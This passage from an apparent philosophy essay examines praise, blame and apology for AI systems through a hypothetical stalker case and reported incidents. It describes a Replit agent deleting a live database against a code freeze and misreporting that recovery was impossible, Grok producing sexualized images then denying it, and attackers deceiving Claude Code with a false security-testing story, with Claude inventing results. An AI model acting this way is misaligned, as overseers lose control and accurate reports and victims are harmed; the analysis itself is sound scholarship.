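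Rosell (2014), in a review of Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, isn't convinced that fairness justifies treating praise and blame differently. He argues that giving a student an A she didn't earn is as unfair as giving her an F she didn't earn. Nelkin accepts that luck distributes people's abilities unequally but thinks praise can still be appropriate, and Rosell asks why the same luck should count against blame. He suspects that the ordinary difference between praise and blame owes more to good manners and practical limits on what we can know. Nelkin also questions the fairness argument, since whether somebody is blameworthy is a separate question from whether to sanction them.

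The fairness argument is even weaker for machines if blame doesn't hurt them. The argument from "ought implies can" doesn't depend on blame causing harm, so it is the better reason for applying the asymmetry to an AI system. But it assumes that the model is subject to moral requirements, and someone who doubts this will also doubt that its refusal fulfils one.

Other philosophers reject the asymmetry. Russell quotes Watson's remark that, as far as he knew, Wolf and Nelkin were its only adherents. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that an addict is exempt from blame because something has damaged his ability to recognise and respond to reasons, not because he couldn't have done otherwise. On their view, praise and blame require the same abilities, so a model could qualify for both or for neither.

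### Can the refusal be the model's and the compliance its maker's?

Many users seem to praise a chatbot when it declines to help a bully but blame the company when it helps one. Wolf's view is the strongest defence of this habit. A model that refuses for the right reasons has exercised the ability that matters, even if training left it no alternative. A model that nobody trained to notice people in hiding may be like JoJo, and in that case only its developer can be blamed for what it writes.

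This defence works only if the two models are different. Versions A and C may involve the same model with the same weights, given the same words. If it refused in version C because it recognised that the woman wanted to stay hidden, it could have recognised this in version A too. Nothing in version A seems to have prevented it from doing so, since the man asked once, plainly, and didn't spend two hours wearing it down. That makes the model more like Rose than like JoJo. So anyone who admires its refusals has to accept that some of its compliance is its own fault, unless they can point to something that prevented it from refusing.

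The opposite combination, in which the compliance belongs to the model and the refusal to its maker, sounds less natural but has a good defence. Some companies run a separate program that checks requests and blocks some of them. If that program stopped the man's request, the model never refused anything. A man who stays at home every evening because he is wearing an electronic tag doesn't deserve praise for it, but if the tag fails and he goes out and robs someone, he is to blame for the robbery. Similarly, even when a refusal comes from inside the model, the model may deserve blame for complying but no praise for refusing, if its refusals are only reflexes added by training while writing the message draws on everything it can do.

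The fact that the developer trained the model does not by itself support either combination, because training produced both the model's refusals and its compliance. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that has an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering and acts on it. On their account, the robot shows good will and is praiseworthy in the attributability sense, just as their profit-seeking taxi is blameworthy. They also argue that a ruthless driver is ruthless however he became so, and the same should be true of a kind robot.

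They call the robot's good will partial because it wants only one of the things that morality asks for. It might tell a patient a comforting lie without hesitation. A model's refusal in version C may likewise show that it cares about people who are hiding, without showing that it cares about honesty.

Even this account treats praise and blame differently, though. A lack of concern explains an act only if the agent could fairly easily have had the concern, which is how Altehenger and colleagues excuse toddlers. Good will can explain an act without meeting that condition, because the desire is present. A toddler who pats her crying brother because she wants him to feel better could therefore deserve praise, though nobody could blame her for ignoring him. This is close to Wolf's result, reached without discussing freedom. In practice, the difference can make a model harder to praise than to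 blame, because praise requires evidence that it has a concern for the woman and acted on it, while blame requires only evidence that a concern it might well have had was missing or too weak.

Luck raises a further difficulty. One of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part. It seems to deserve more admiration than the model in version C, because so many other agents were going along with the attack. But most of the agents ran on the same weights. If we judge the weights by what they usually do, one refusal barely improves our opinion of them. If we judge each run separately, we have to say what made this agent better than the rest. It may have read something different or had an easier task. Or the difference may have come from a random choice of words, in which case the refusal was more accidental than the grocer's honesty.

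### Thanks and compliments

Suppose the man's messages come out in court and the woman learns that the chatbot refused to help him. She will be relieved, and she may feel grateful. We can be grateful *that* something happened, as farmers are when it rains, without being grateful *to* anyone. Gratitude to the model would be fitting only if the refusal showed regard for her.

Shoemaker (2025), summarising his book *The Architecture of Blame and Praise* (2024), treats gratitude as the counterpart of anger. On his account, anger is fitting only if its target has empathy. So someone who thinks a chatbot lacks that empathy can't consistently thank it either, except out of politeness.

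The book begins with a puzzle from psychology. People blame a wrongdoer less if emotion overwhelmed him, but they don't praise a good deed less if emotion prompted it. Shoemaker thinks that blame and praise are still symmetrical overall, and that philosophers have missed this because they overlooked mockery, a form of blame whose positive counterpart is the compliment. Both respond to how well someone performs by some standard, in areas such as sport, cooking or argument, and they are typically not moral. He defends all these forms of blame and praise without claiming that anyone deserves them, so on his view none of them requires free will. The determinism that bothered Reid about Cato therefore doesn't rule out complimenting a machine.

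Complimenting a chatbot on its refusal is fairly easy to defend, because it can refuse well or badly. If a man asks for a woman's address, a good refusal might tell him plainly why the chatbot won't help, avoid lecturing him, and mention that a court can deal with matters such as access to children without his learning where she lives. We can admire that as we admire a well-made argument, whatever we think about the model's good will.

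Mockery is a harder case. Refusing to explain how to stop a computer program is ridiculous and a real failure, so it meets two of Shoemaker's conditions. But he says that to mock someone is to make fun of them in a way that could foreseeably embarrass them. If nothing embarrasses the chatbot, people who share screenshots of its silliest refusals are either just joking or mocking the company.

### How much credit do people give?

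Researchers have run far fewer experiments on praise for machines than on blame. In Lima and colleagues' study of bail decisions, participants' answers about praise tended to go together with their answers about blame, which suggests that they didn't treat praise as a separate matter.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults pairs of moral judgments, one by people and one by GPT-4, without saying where they came from. The participants rated GPT-4's as better in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy they seemed. When told afterwards that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

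In Shoemaker's terms, these ratings are closer to compliments than to gratitude. The participants were assessing a piece of writing and could find it wise without crediting its author with good will, just as a reader may admire a coward's speech on courage. Giving advice also required no sacrifice from the model, which didn't have to act on it. A more useful experiment would show people a model's refusal together with its answers to several similar requests, some harmless and some not, and ask whether the model deserved credit for refusing. If participants withdrew their praise on learning that the model also refused honest couriers who used the same words, they would be judging it much as Arpaly judges the grocer.

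## Can an AI system apologise for what it helped to do?

When the woman in the courier case shows the chatbot its message, it explains itself and then apologises. Among people, a sincere apology involves all three kinds of responsibility. Suppose the salesman goes back to the widow. To apologise sincerely, rather than just say he is sorry she is upset, he has to accept that the sale was something he did and that it reflects on him. He has to tell her why he did it without pretending that his reasons were good. And he has to accept that she has a right to be angry and may refuse to forgive him.

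Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can't apologise, however well they choose their words. They know of no scholar who has defended the opposite view, but they think the point needs an argument because many users respond to the words as if they were a real apology. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it gave "the other day" had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, then asked what the topic had been.

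### Twelve features of a full apology

Magnus and colleagues measure chatbots against what the philosopher Nick Smith (not Angela Smith, who developed the theory of answerability) calls a categorical apology. This is the most serious kind of apology, and he lists twelve features typical of it. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold. The table applies Nick Smith's list to the apology that the woman receives in her new conversation.

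| Feature of a categorical apology | The chatbot's apology to the woman |
|---|---|
| It acknowledges the facts | Only the facts she has supplied |
| It accepts responsibility | In words, though it might do the same for a message it never wrote |
| The person apologising is responsible, not a third party | Disputed: the same model, but a different conversation |
| It acknowledges each harm and doesn't substitute a lesser one | Possible, but "ordinary drafting" makes the fault sound smaller than it was |
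| It identifies the principle that makes the harm wrong | Yes |
| Offender and victim share that principle | Only if the model has lasting concerns |
| It recognises the victim as a moral agent | In words |
| It expresses unconditional regret | In words |
| It reaches the victim | Yes |
| It commits the offender to reform and redress | It can promise this but not carry it out |
| The offender has sincere intentions | Disputed |
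| The offender feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | Not if it feels nothing |

Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot does no better than the bank's recording. The comparison seems too harsh about the wording, since a chatbot, unlike a recording, can identify the principle that somebody broke. But it is fair about the rest of the list, because most of it concerns the person who is apologising.

They also see that the list alone can't prove their conclusion. If the twelve features together make up an apology, with no single one essential, a chatbot falls so far short that it doesn't apologise at all. But Nick Smith treats the list as an ideal for measuring real apologies, many of which fall short of it. On his reading, chatbots might still give genuine, if very light, apologies.

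### Who is the "I" in "I apologise"?

Magnus and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion by arguing that chatbots lack the linguistic agency an apology requires. Many philosophers think that sincerely asserting something requires a belief and an intention to communicate it, and that chatbots have neither. Magnus and colleagues agree, but they acknowledge that others, such as Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, find states in language models that are at least somewhat like beliefs. So they offer two further arguments that don't depend on settling that disagreement.

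Apologising is what J. L. Austin called a performative, an utterance that does something when the right person makes it in the right circumstances. A spectator who shouts "out" may be correct, but only the umpire's call puts the player out. Similarly, a chatbot could have accurate beliefs about a wrong and still lack the standing to apologise for it. But nobody needs an office to apologise. The salesman has standing because he sold the boiler, so whether a chatbot has standing depends largely on whether the deed was its own. Anyone who thinks the courier message expressed the model's indifference has already granted the model much of the standing it needs.

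The other argument concerns the first person. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that she is angry, not that you are. A model has learned from a vast number of other people's sentences containing "I", and repeating them doesn't give it beliefs about itself. For example, when a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in a story it had written was male, it attributed the choice to "a subconscious bias on my part". A person would say this, but it is doubtful that Gemini has a conscious mind from which a bias could be hidden.

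Children also learn "I" from other people, though, and what matters is whether a speaker comes to use the word to refer to itself. Some models can report preferences they acquired in training, so they aren't always just repeating how other people use "I". An apology requires more, because its "I" has to refer to whoever did the act. In the woman's new conversation, the model has only her word that it did the act.

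### Fire engines and constellations

Some philosophers accept that chatbots don't assert anything but think we can usefully pretend that they do. Magnus and colleagues consider whether we could also pretend that chatbots apologise. They use a distinction that Fintan Mallory, who defends the pretence about assertion, borrows from Kendall Walton, between pretending out of interest in the story and pretending in order to convey something about the real world. A child who climbs on the sofa and declares it a fire engine is interested in the fire engine, and could use the bath instead. A friend who tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there is using the story of the Greek hunter only to point out real stars.

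Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions is useful, much as talking about Orion's belt helps us find real stars. We can treat its sentence about train times as a claim, check it if we need to, and catch the train. Pretending that it apologises is more like a child's game with a pretend fire engine, because it gives us only an imaginary offender with imaginary remorse.

Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and declined to apologise when it had made none, users could learn something from its apologies about what had happened. The courier case is a good way to test chatbots for this. A person in the model's place would owe the woman a real apology after version A. After version B, he would owe her something closer to an explanation, that he was sorry it had happened and that the man had lied to him by posing as a courier.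 If a model can see the conversation and still gives the same contrite answer in both versions, users can't learn from its apology what happened.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had ignored his instructions and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

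Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* also reports that the agent listed what it had done wrong, said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and, when asked, scored the damage at 95 out of 100.

Judged by its wording, this is a better confession than many contractors would give. The agent acknowledged the facts, accepted responsibility and named the instructions it had broken, all to the person it had harmed. It also had more right to say "I" than the chatbot in the woman's new conversation, because it was answering the man it had been working for, about the same work.

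But the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, and he then restored it himself. He suspected that the agent had either made this up or didn't know what was possible. It was wrong about what mattered most to him, and its severe self-criticism may have made the mistake easier to believe. The agent's claim that it panicked when its queries came back empty is also hard to assess. An engineer could check whether the queries came back empty, but it's unclear how anyone could check whether the agent panicked. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged its account.

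He had already got the same agent to write an apology email the day before he discovered the deletion. He thought the email contained lies or half-truths, and it left him no safer the next day.

Replit made the amends that its agent couldn't. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating the database the agent works on from the live one, and started building a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Lemkin had said he would never trust Replit again, but he warmly welcomed the changes, which protect customers whether or not the agent regrets anything. If an apology should commit the offender to reform and redress, most of the apology came from Masad.

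### Can a system with a memory keep a promise?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots also lack the moral agency to apologise. Accepting an apology presupposes that the offender can make a credible commitment. By accepting it, the victim, in Pamela Hieronymi's phrase, "ratifies, or makes real, the offender's change of heart". A chatbot that forgets everything when the chat window closes has no lasting change of heart to ratify. They add that if a chatbot behaves better after apologising, the improvement doesn't come from a decision expressed in the apology.

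Writing in 2025, they noted that better versions could already draw on earlier conversations. Many coding agents now also read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and some can add to it. Suppose an agent apologises for deleting a database and writes in the file that it must never run a command on live data without asking. In the next session it reads the note and asks. The improvement does come from the apology. A man who forgets his sister's birthday, apologises and puts the date in his calendar is keeping his promise, even though he relies on the calendar to remember it.

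Nick Smith also expects the offender to go on "resisting opportunities and temptations to reoffend". Lemkin's agent had explicit instructions not to change anything, and it changed things anyway. So a note that an agent writes for itself is a commitment only if it holds when the agent has some reason to ignore it. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a task that it can finish quickly only by breaking the rule it wrote for itself. They should compare the result with that of an agent whose user wrote the same rule. If the two behave alike, the apology contributed only a line of text that the user could have typed.

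Memory of this kind also protects only the people whose records the system keeps. An agent that remembers Lemkin's project can promise him to be more careful with it. But a note from the woman's conversation wouldn't change how the model answers her former partner, so any useful promise would have to come from the developer.

Magnus and colleagues concede that better systems may manage more of Nick Smith's list. They might credibly signal that they will avoid an error in future, identify the right moral principle, and show remorse in proportion to the harm. Magnus and colleagues doubt that a machine could *share* a commitment to the principle, and they insist that it still wouldn't feel remorse or take responsibility. But they allow that the benefits of chatbots that apologise elaborately could one day outweigh the risks. If being moved to make amends is enough for guilt, such a system may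 be close to guilt.

### Grok's two letters

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. It also altered pictures of children. Grok was complying with harmful requests, and in many cases the victim could see both the request and the result.

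At the turn of the year, Grok's account posted a letter addressed to "Dear Community" that expressed deep regret for generating an image of two young girls in sexualized clothing, called this a failure in safeguards, apologised for any harm, and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) quoted the letter without mentioning how it came about. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". Another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote one telling people who objected to "just pixels" that they could log off. Others had it rewrite the apology in the voice of a *Star Wars* character.

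The request doesn't by itself make the apology insincere, because people who apologise only when told to sometimes mean it. The defiant letter doesn't prove the apology insincere either, since a novelist who regrets a cruel remark can still write a convincing speech for a character who doesn't. But we know that the novelist regrets it from what she says and does when nobody is giving her instructions. Both of Grok's letters were answers to writing tasks, so neither is evidence of its attitude to the girls.

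Grok's other conduct is better evidence of whether its apology was sincere, and it suggests that it wasn't. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that two days after the apology Grok told a user that it didn't generate images of children in bikinis at all. Techdirt says that nothing had changed five days on, and quotes *Wired*'s count of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. If a man apologised for a theft, then denied it and kept stealing, we wouldn't need a theory of sincerity to judge his apology.

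Even if the letter had been sincere, it would have been a poor apology by Nick Smith's standard, because it was addressed to a "community" and not to the girls or their parents. It also made a promise on xAI's behalf that nobody appears to have authorised. A press officer can say that her company is reviewing something because the company has authorised her to say so. xAI didn't immediately respond to the Los Angeles Times, and according to the newsletter essay *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), Reuters got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

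Several news organisations nevertheless reported that Grok had apologised or was fixing the problem. The essay argues that this let the company avoid the questions, since readers would assume that someone had admitted the fault. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the essay's claim that only a sentient being could apologise. Even if Grok had felt remorse, it couldn't have told reporters who chose its safeguards or when xAI would tighten them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* quotes a user who remarked how easy it is to apologise when you are a piece of code that "can't meaningfully face consequences".

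xAI can apologise when it wants to, and did so in 2025 after Grok praised Adolf Hitler, according to the Los Angeles Times. This time, Musk eventually said that people who used Grok in this way would face consequences. A later Techdirt article reports that xAI, which victims were already suing, had sued a user. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two attorneys general also sued several of Musk's companies in November.

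Replit's agent and xAI's Grok both produced fluent admissions of fault. Lemkin could ignore the agent's confession and lose very little, because Replit answered for its product. The women and children whose pictures Grok altered had almost nothing besides the chatbot's letter.

### Which apologies do users prefer?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on an experiment about how people receive these apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 participants read short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. In one it suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving, in another it cited an article that didn't exist, and in the third it got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one described how the mistake came about, and the empathic one focused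 on how it might have affected Alice.

| Mistake | Favourite | How clear was the preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | It clearly beat both of the others |
| Biased career advice | Empathic | It clearly beat both of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory | No reliable difference between any two |

The explanatory apology ranked first overall, and about half of those who chose it said they appreciated having an explanation. The rote apology ranked last for all three mistakes, although people who chose it liked its brevity.

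Of the three cases, the biased advice is the closest to a moral wrong, and the explanation lost its advantage there. The chatbot told Alice that its assumption reflected biases in its training set, and some participants heard this as an excuse. They had a point, because someone with a good excuse has less to apologise for. The chatbot that tells the woman it treated the request "as ordinary drafting" runs the same risk, since she may reasonably reply that the man had said what the message was for.

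Participants who thought that chatbots had *less* agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. They seem to have liked the kind words without believing that there was any kindness behind them. This is some evidence against the claim that pretending a chatbot apologises does nothing for us, since the pretence may make an awkward moment easier, as good manners do. But Magnus and colleagues already grant that even rote apologies can have this value, and deny only that they can repair a serious wrong.

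The experiment doesn't show whether they could. The mistakes were small, the chatbot always corrected them, and Alice was always satisfied at the end. A woman whose former partner has found her is in a very different position from Alice. Participants also couldn't choose a correction without an apology, and some of their comments suggest that they would have liked one.

*Who's Sorry Now* reviews earlier studies of robots that suggest another reason for caution. In one of them, human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves for a mistake, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external. If trust depends on matching the explanation to the machine's appearance, a company can win it back without finding out what went wrong. Chatbots' habit of agreeing also lets them apologise without anyone finding out what went wrong. *Who's Sorry Now* points out that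 a person whose apology you reject will often push back and ask why, and that the two of you may reach a shared understanding that way. Chatbots tend to accept blame for whatever the user dislikes, so that argument never starts.

### Owning a mistake without grovelling

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them, and try to learn from them as an ethically mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do. When Claude declines a request, it should say openly that it isn't helping and shouldn't quietly hand over worse work, although it needn't always give its reasons.

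This covers much of Nick Smith's list, including the facts, the responsibility and the effort to reform, but leaves out the demand that the offender feel guilty. "Learn" is the difficult word, because the model may be unable to keep a promise to do better next time.

The demand for honesty is more useful to the woman in the courier case, because an honest reply would differ from the apology she got. The model could begin by telling her that it has no record of the conversation with her former partner. It could add that if an assistant like it wrote the message after he explained what he was doing, that was a serious wrong, and that she could ask the company to investigate. It could also ask whether she is safe. This reply would express less contrition, and some users would rate it lower than a warm apology, but all of it could be true.

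## Which test matters when an AI system carries out a harmful request?

If the woman in the courier case complains to the company, someone there will have to work out what went wrong and what to do about it. The three tests help with different parts of that job. Their verdicts also differ between version A, where the man told the model that she was hiding from him, and version B, where he posed as a courier. The table assumes that in both versions the sister replied with the address and the woman had to move again.

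| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version A | Yes, if it often writes such messages knowing what they are for | Thinly, and only in the man's conversation | Doubtful |
| Model, version B | Slight carelessness at most | As in version A, with less to answer for | No |
| Man, version A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man, version B | Yes, and his lie counts against him too | Yes | Yes |
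| Developer, version A | Yes, if it took too little care | Yes | Yes, if it could easily have prevented this |
| Developer, version B | Only if it ignored how often users lie | Yes | Unclear |

The man is responsible in every sense in both versions. If anything, he is more blameworthy in version B, because he probably would not have lied unless he expected someone to object. On the desire-based account of blame, the lie excuses the model.

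The "doubtful" in the model's row for version A reflects philosophers' disagreement about what resentment requires as much as a shortage of facts.

The developer knew nothing of the man's request in either version. Voinea, Register and colleagues, writing about chatbots whose users have harmed themselves or others, argue that such ignorance doesn't clear a company of responsibility. A novelist has no control over a book once readers have it, but an AI company can update its chatbot, put subjects off limits and monitor how people use it. They hold companies responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though no company can fully control what its chatbot writes. A company can foresee that some men will ask for help finding a former partner, and that some of them will lie about it. But a developer can much more easily stop a model from helping someone who has stated his purpose. The woman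 can therefore ask in version A why the model helped the man after he stated his purpose, and in version B how many such lies the company expected and what it did about them.

### A campaign run on a false story

Something like version B has happened on a large scale. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in September 2025 and traced it to a group that it believes, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators falsely told it that it was helping a legitimate security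 firm to test defences. They also hid the wider plan from it.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. But the share of the work someone does is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. A labourer who digs nine-tenths of a tunnel into a bank vault, believing it is a drain, deserves hardly any blame. The operators chose the targets, invented the story and kept returning to direct the work, so they are responsible in all three senses.

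But the excuse may have weakened as the work went on. Suppose a man hires a locksmith to test the doors of an office, and the locksmith opens them. The locksmith has done nothing wrong. If the man then asks him to search the drawers and put the most valuable letters on top, he should start to doubt the man's story. Claude later extracted private data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, which is odd in a defensive test. Perhaps no single run of Claude had enough context to become suspicious, since the operators deliberately withheld it. If one did have enough, its conduct from then on was closer to version A.

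This account comes from Anthropic, which had to correct it the next day because it had greatly overstated the speed of the attack. Any developer would also rather say its model was deceived than that it was careless about victims. An outside investigation, like METR's of the attack on Hugging Face, could check whether the false story explains everything the model did.

### What each verdict would allow

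If the company in the courier case finds that its model has too little concern for people in hiding, it has reason not to rely on the model where their safety is at stake, to retrain it, and to withdraw it if retraining doesn't help. If instead the man deceived the model, teaching it to care more would do little good, and the company should look for better ways to catch liars. Anthropic did this after the espionage campaign, when it banned the accounts, expanded its detection and built better classifiers, which are programs that flag malicious activity.

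Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists harmful values and limited knowledge of the context as separate reasons why a model may be unsafe. Confusing them leads to the wrong fix. If a company thinks a model was deceived when it was actually indifferent to the harm, the company will add a filter, and the next stalker who words his request differently will get through. The opposite mistake produces a model that needlessly questions honest couriers.

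An engineer could make these decisions without calling the model callous. The word is useful only if it predicts how the model will behave in other cases, because a model that lacks concern for others would probably also treat tenants, patients and children badly. If tests show that the fault is confined to messages about parcels, "callous" is too broad and the engineer's description is better.

Answerability affects how much weight the company can give to the model's explanation, but less directly. A person can be answerable and still lie, so even a fully answerable model would need checking. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public. A model that misreports its work to the people directing it is not a reliable source for anyone else. Its explanation is most useful as a lead. If the explanation is that the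 model overlooked the woman's wish to stay hidden, the company can rerun the man's conversation with that wish made more prominent and see whether the model refuses. A refusal would give the explanation some support. If the model still writes the message, the company should look for another cause, even if the model has apologized.

For the woman, the most pressing part of accountability is amends. She has to pay for another move and may lose her job over it. The model owns nothing, so it can't compensate her even if it is a fitting target of resentment. The man plainly owes her the money. If he can't or won't pay, the developer is the obvious remaining party, and whether it owes her anything depends on the people who built and released the model. In the espionage case, too, amends are due mainly to the organisations that the operators broke into, although the failed attempts show just as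 much about the operators' will.

### Who owes the woman an answer?

Several philosophers think the most important question is which people must answer for what an AI system did. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that machines can't be responsible and asks what people owe to those affected by what machines do. His standard examples are a judge who can't say why a program recommended a longer sentence and a banker who can't say why a program recommended refusing a loan. Both are at fault, both because they don't know what they are doing and because they can't give reasons to the person affected, who has a right to them.

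On this view, a system's own explanations matter only because they help people to answer for it. The chatbot's reply to the woman would at best help the company to write its own reply. Coeckelbergh doesn't ask the company to list every cause. People select what is relevant to the person they are talking to, which is a good reason to have people give the explanations and to ask those affected what they want to know. Someone else may also ask for an explanation on their behalf. If decisions are made too fast for anyone to ask why in time, as in some military systems, he thinks society should consider whether to automate them at all.

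Coeckelbergh says he assumes, without arguing for it, that AI can't be responsible. But much of what he says about human beings would still be true if AI could be responsible. If an employee insults a customer, the company owes the customer an answer, even though the employee owes one too.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the company would have to answer for the harm even if it did nothing wrong. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he took every care and couldn't prevent it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it doesn't require fault. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had an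 obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment of his and gives him nothing to reconsider. Kiener replies, as do Baum, Kiener and others in a later paper, that the driver had an earlier chance to respond to the reasons against hitting a child, when he checked his brakes and watched his speed. That seems right, because we can ask him why he drove as he did, even if we can't sensibly ask why he hit the child instead of missing it.

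Where others see a responsibility gap, Kiener sees too many responsible people. He imagines Carol, whose software speeds a car up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan, who has fitted tyres with less grip. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Each of them has to answer for the crash, and neither can say that half of it belongs to the other. The same goes for testers, designers and regulators who contributed. (A contributor whose faulty backup system never came into play is off the hook, because it caused nothing.)

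In the courier case, Kiener's condition covers the man, the people who trained and tested the model, and those who decided to release it. It also seems to cover the sister, who gave away the address and presumably had some duty to protect it. Kiener can reply that the sister's answer is short, since she thought she was writing to a courier, and that being answerable is different from being to blame. But it would be cruel to make her give that answer in public, and she may be much easier to reach than anyone at the company.

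Kiener sees a version of this problem, since holding everybody answerable is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer, because others can then hold that person answerable without injustice. A company could do this by naming one person to deal with the woman, so that she needn't find out which engineer did what. Kiener also suggests that those who are more responsible may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may make sense to approach them first. In the courier case the most responsible person is the man, whom the woman least wants to hear from, so what the company tells her will matter more to her than its share in the harm would suggest.

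Kiener doubts that we would still need blame if strict answerability worked well, although blame may follow if the answers reveal fault. This view fits the developer in version B, which may have been as careful as the lorry driver, but not the man, because we already know he was at fault.

### When the overseer isn't honest

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply strict answerability to agents that act for long periods without supervision. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of such an agent, so the person in charge has to set its aims, limits and priorities beforehand and revise them after inspecting what it did.

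Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Over some weeks it turns down so many meetings that a student loses her supervision, though no single refusal looks wrong. The student can demand an answer. The leader may justify the pattern, or admit that her instructions were inadequate but explain why she couldn't have known. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. If her instructions were reasonable and the agent failed to follow them, the company that supplied it has to answer. Both may have to answer in full for the same harm because, as Baum and colleagues put it, "Responsibility is not a pie". They leave open who should pay compensation.

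This works well for an honest overseer who has made a mistake. In the courier case, however, the man instructs the model, and in version A it did exactly what he wanted and failed to follow the developer's rules, which he was trying to get round. He and the developer were both setting the model's limits, and they wanted opposite things. Baum and colleagues leave cases with more than one such party for later work, but a harmful request to a commercial chatbot is nearly always such a case. Only the developer's rules were there to protect the woman, so the demand to inspect and revise them falls mainly on the developer. The paper's strictest requirement, that people should delay using a high-risk agent they can't oversee effectively, also applies to the developer.

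Not everyone thinks that human answers are enough. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that assertions and promises create obligations between particular people. If an assistant tells you that a film starts at eight and it doesn't, you have a complaint against whoever told you. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner doesn't capture this, and that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot. Either the chatbot doesn't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Löhr prefers the second option.

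The courier message raises no such difficulty, because the man sent it and the lie is his. But no human wrote or sent the explanation the woman receives. A company could stand by what its chatbot says, as a shop may honour a price an assistant quoted by mistake. But it can't honestly stand by "I gave too little weight to your wish" unless it has found out whether that is true, and if it has, it can tell her itself.

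### Who handed over the work?

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats attributability as the central test but applies it to human beings. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he hits someone, yet we trace the injury back to his decision to drink and drive. Porter argues that people who hand a task over to an autonomous system are in a similar position, because they gave up control and so can't use the lack of it as an excuse. Porter traces the harm to decisions at several levels, made by the person who set the system to work, the regulators who approved it and the developers who made it fit for the task.

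Porter takes this use of "attributability" from Scanlon. In this sense, a harm is attributable to someone if they can be morally appraised for it, whether or not it expresses their character. But a decision to hand over a dangerous task shows what risks a person will impose on others, so it often meets the stricter definition too.

Someone can be open to appraisal without being blameworthy. To assess blame, Porter asks whether the people involved were negligent and whether handing over the task served a purpose that justified the risk. This test is demanding because a developer who takes every precaution can still fail it by releasing a product that nobody should have released.

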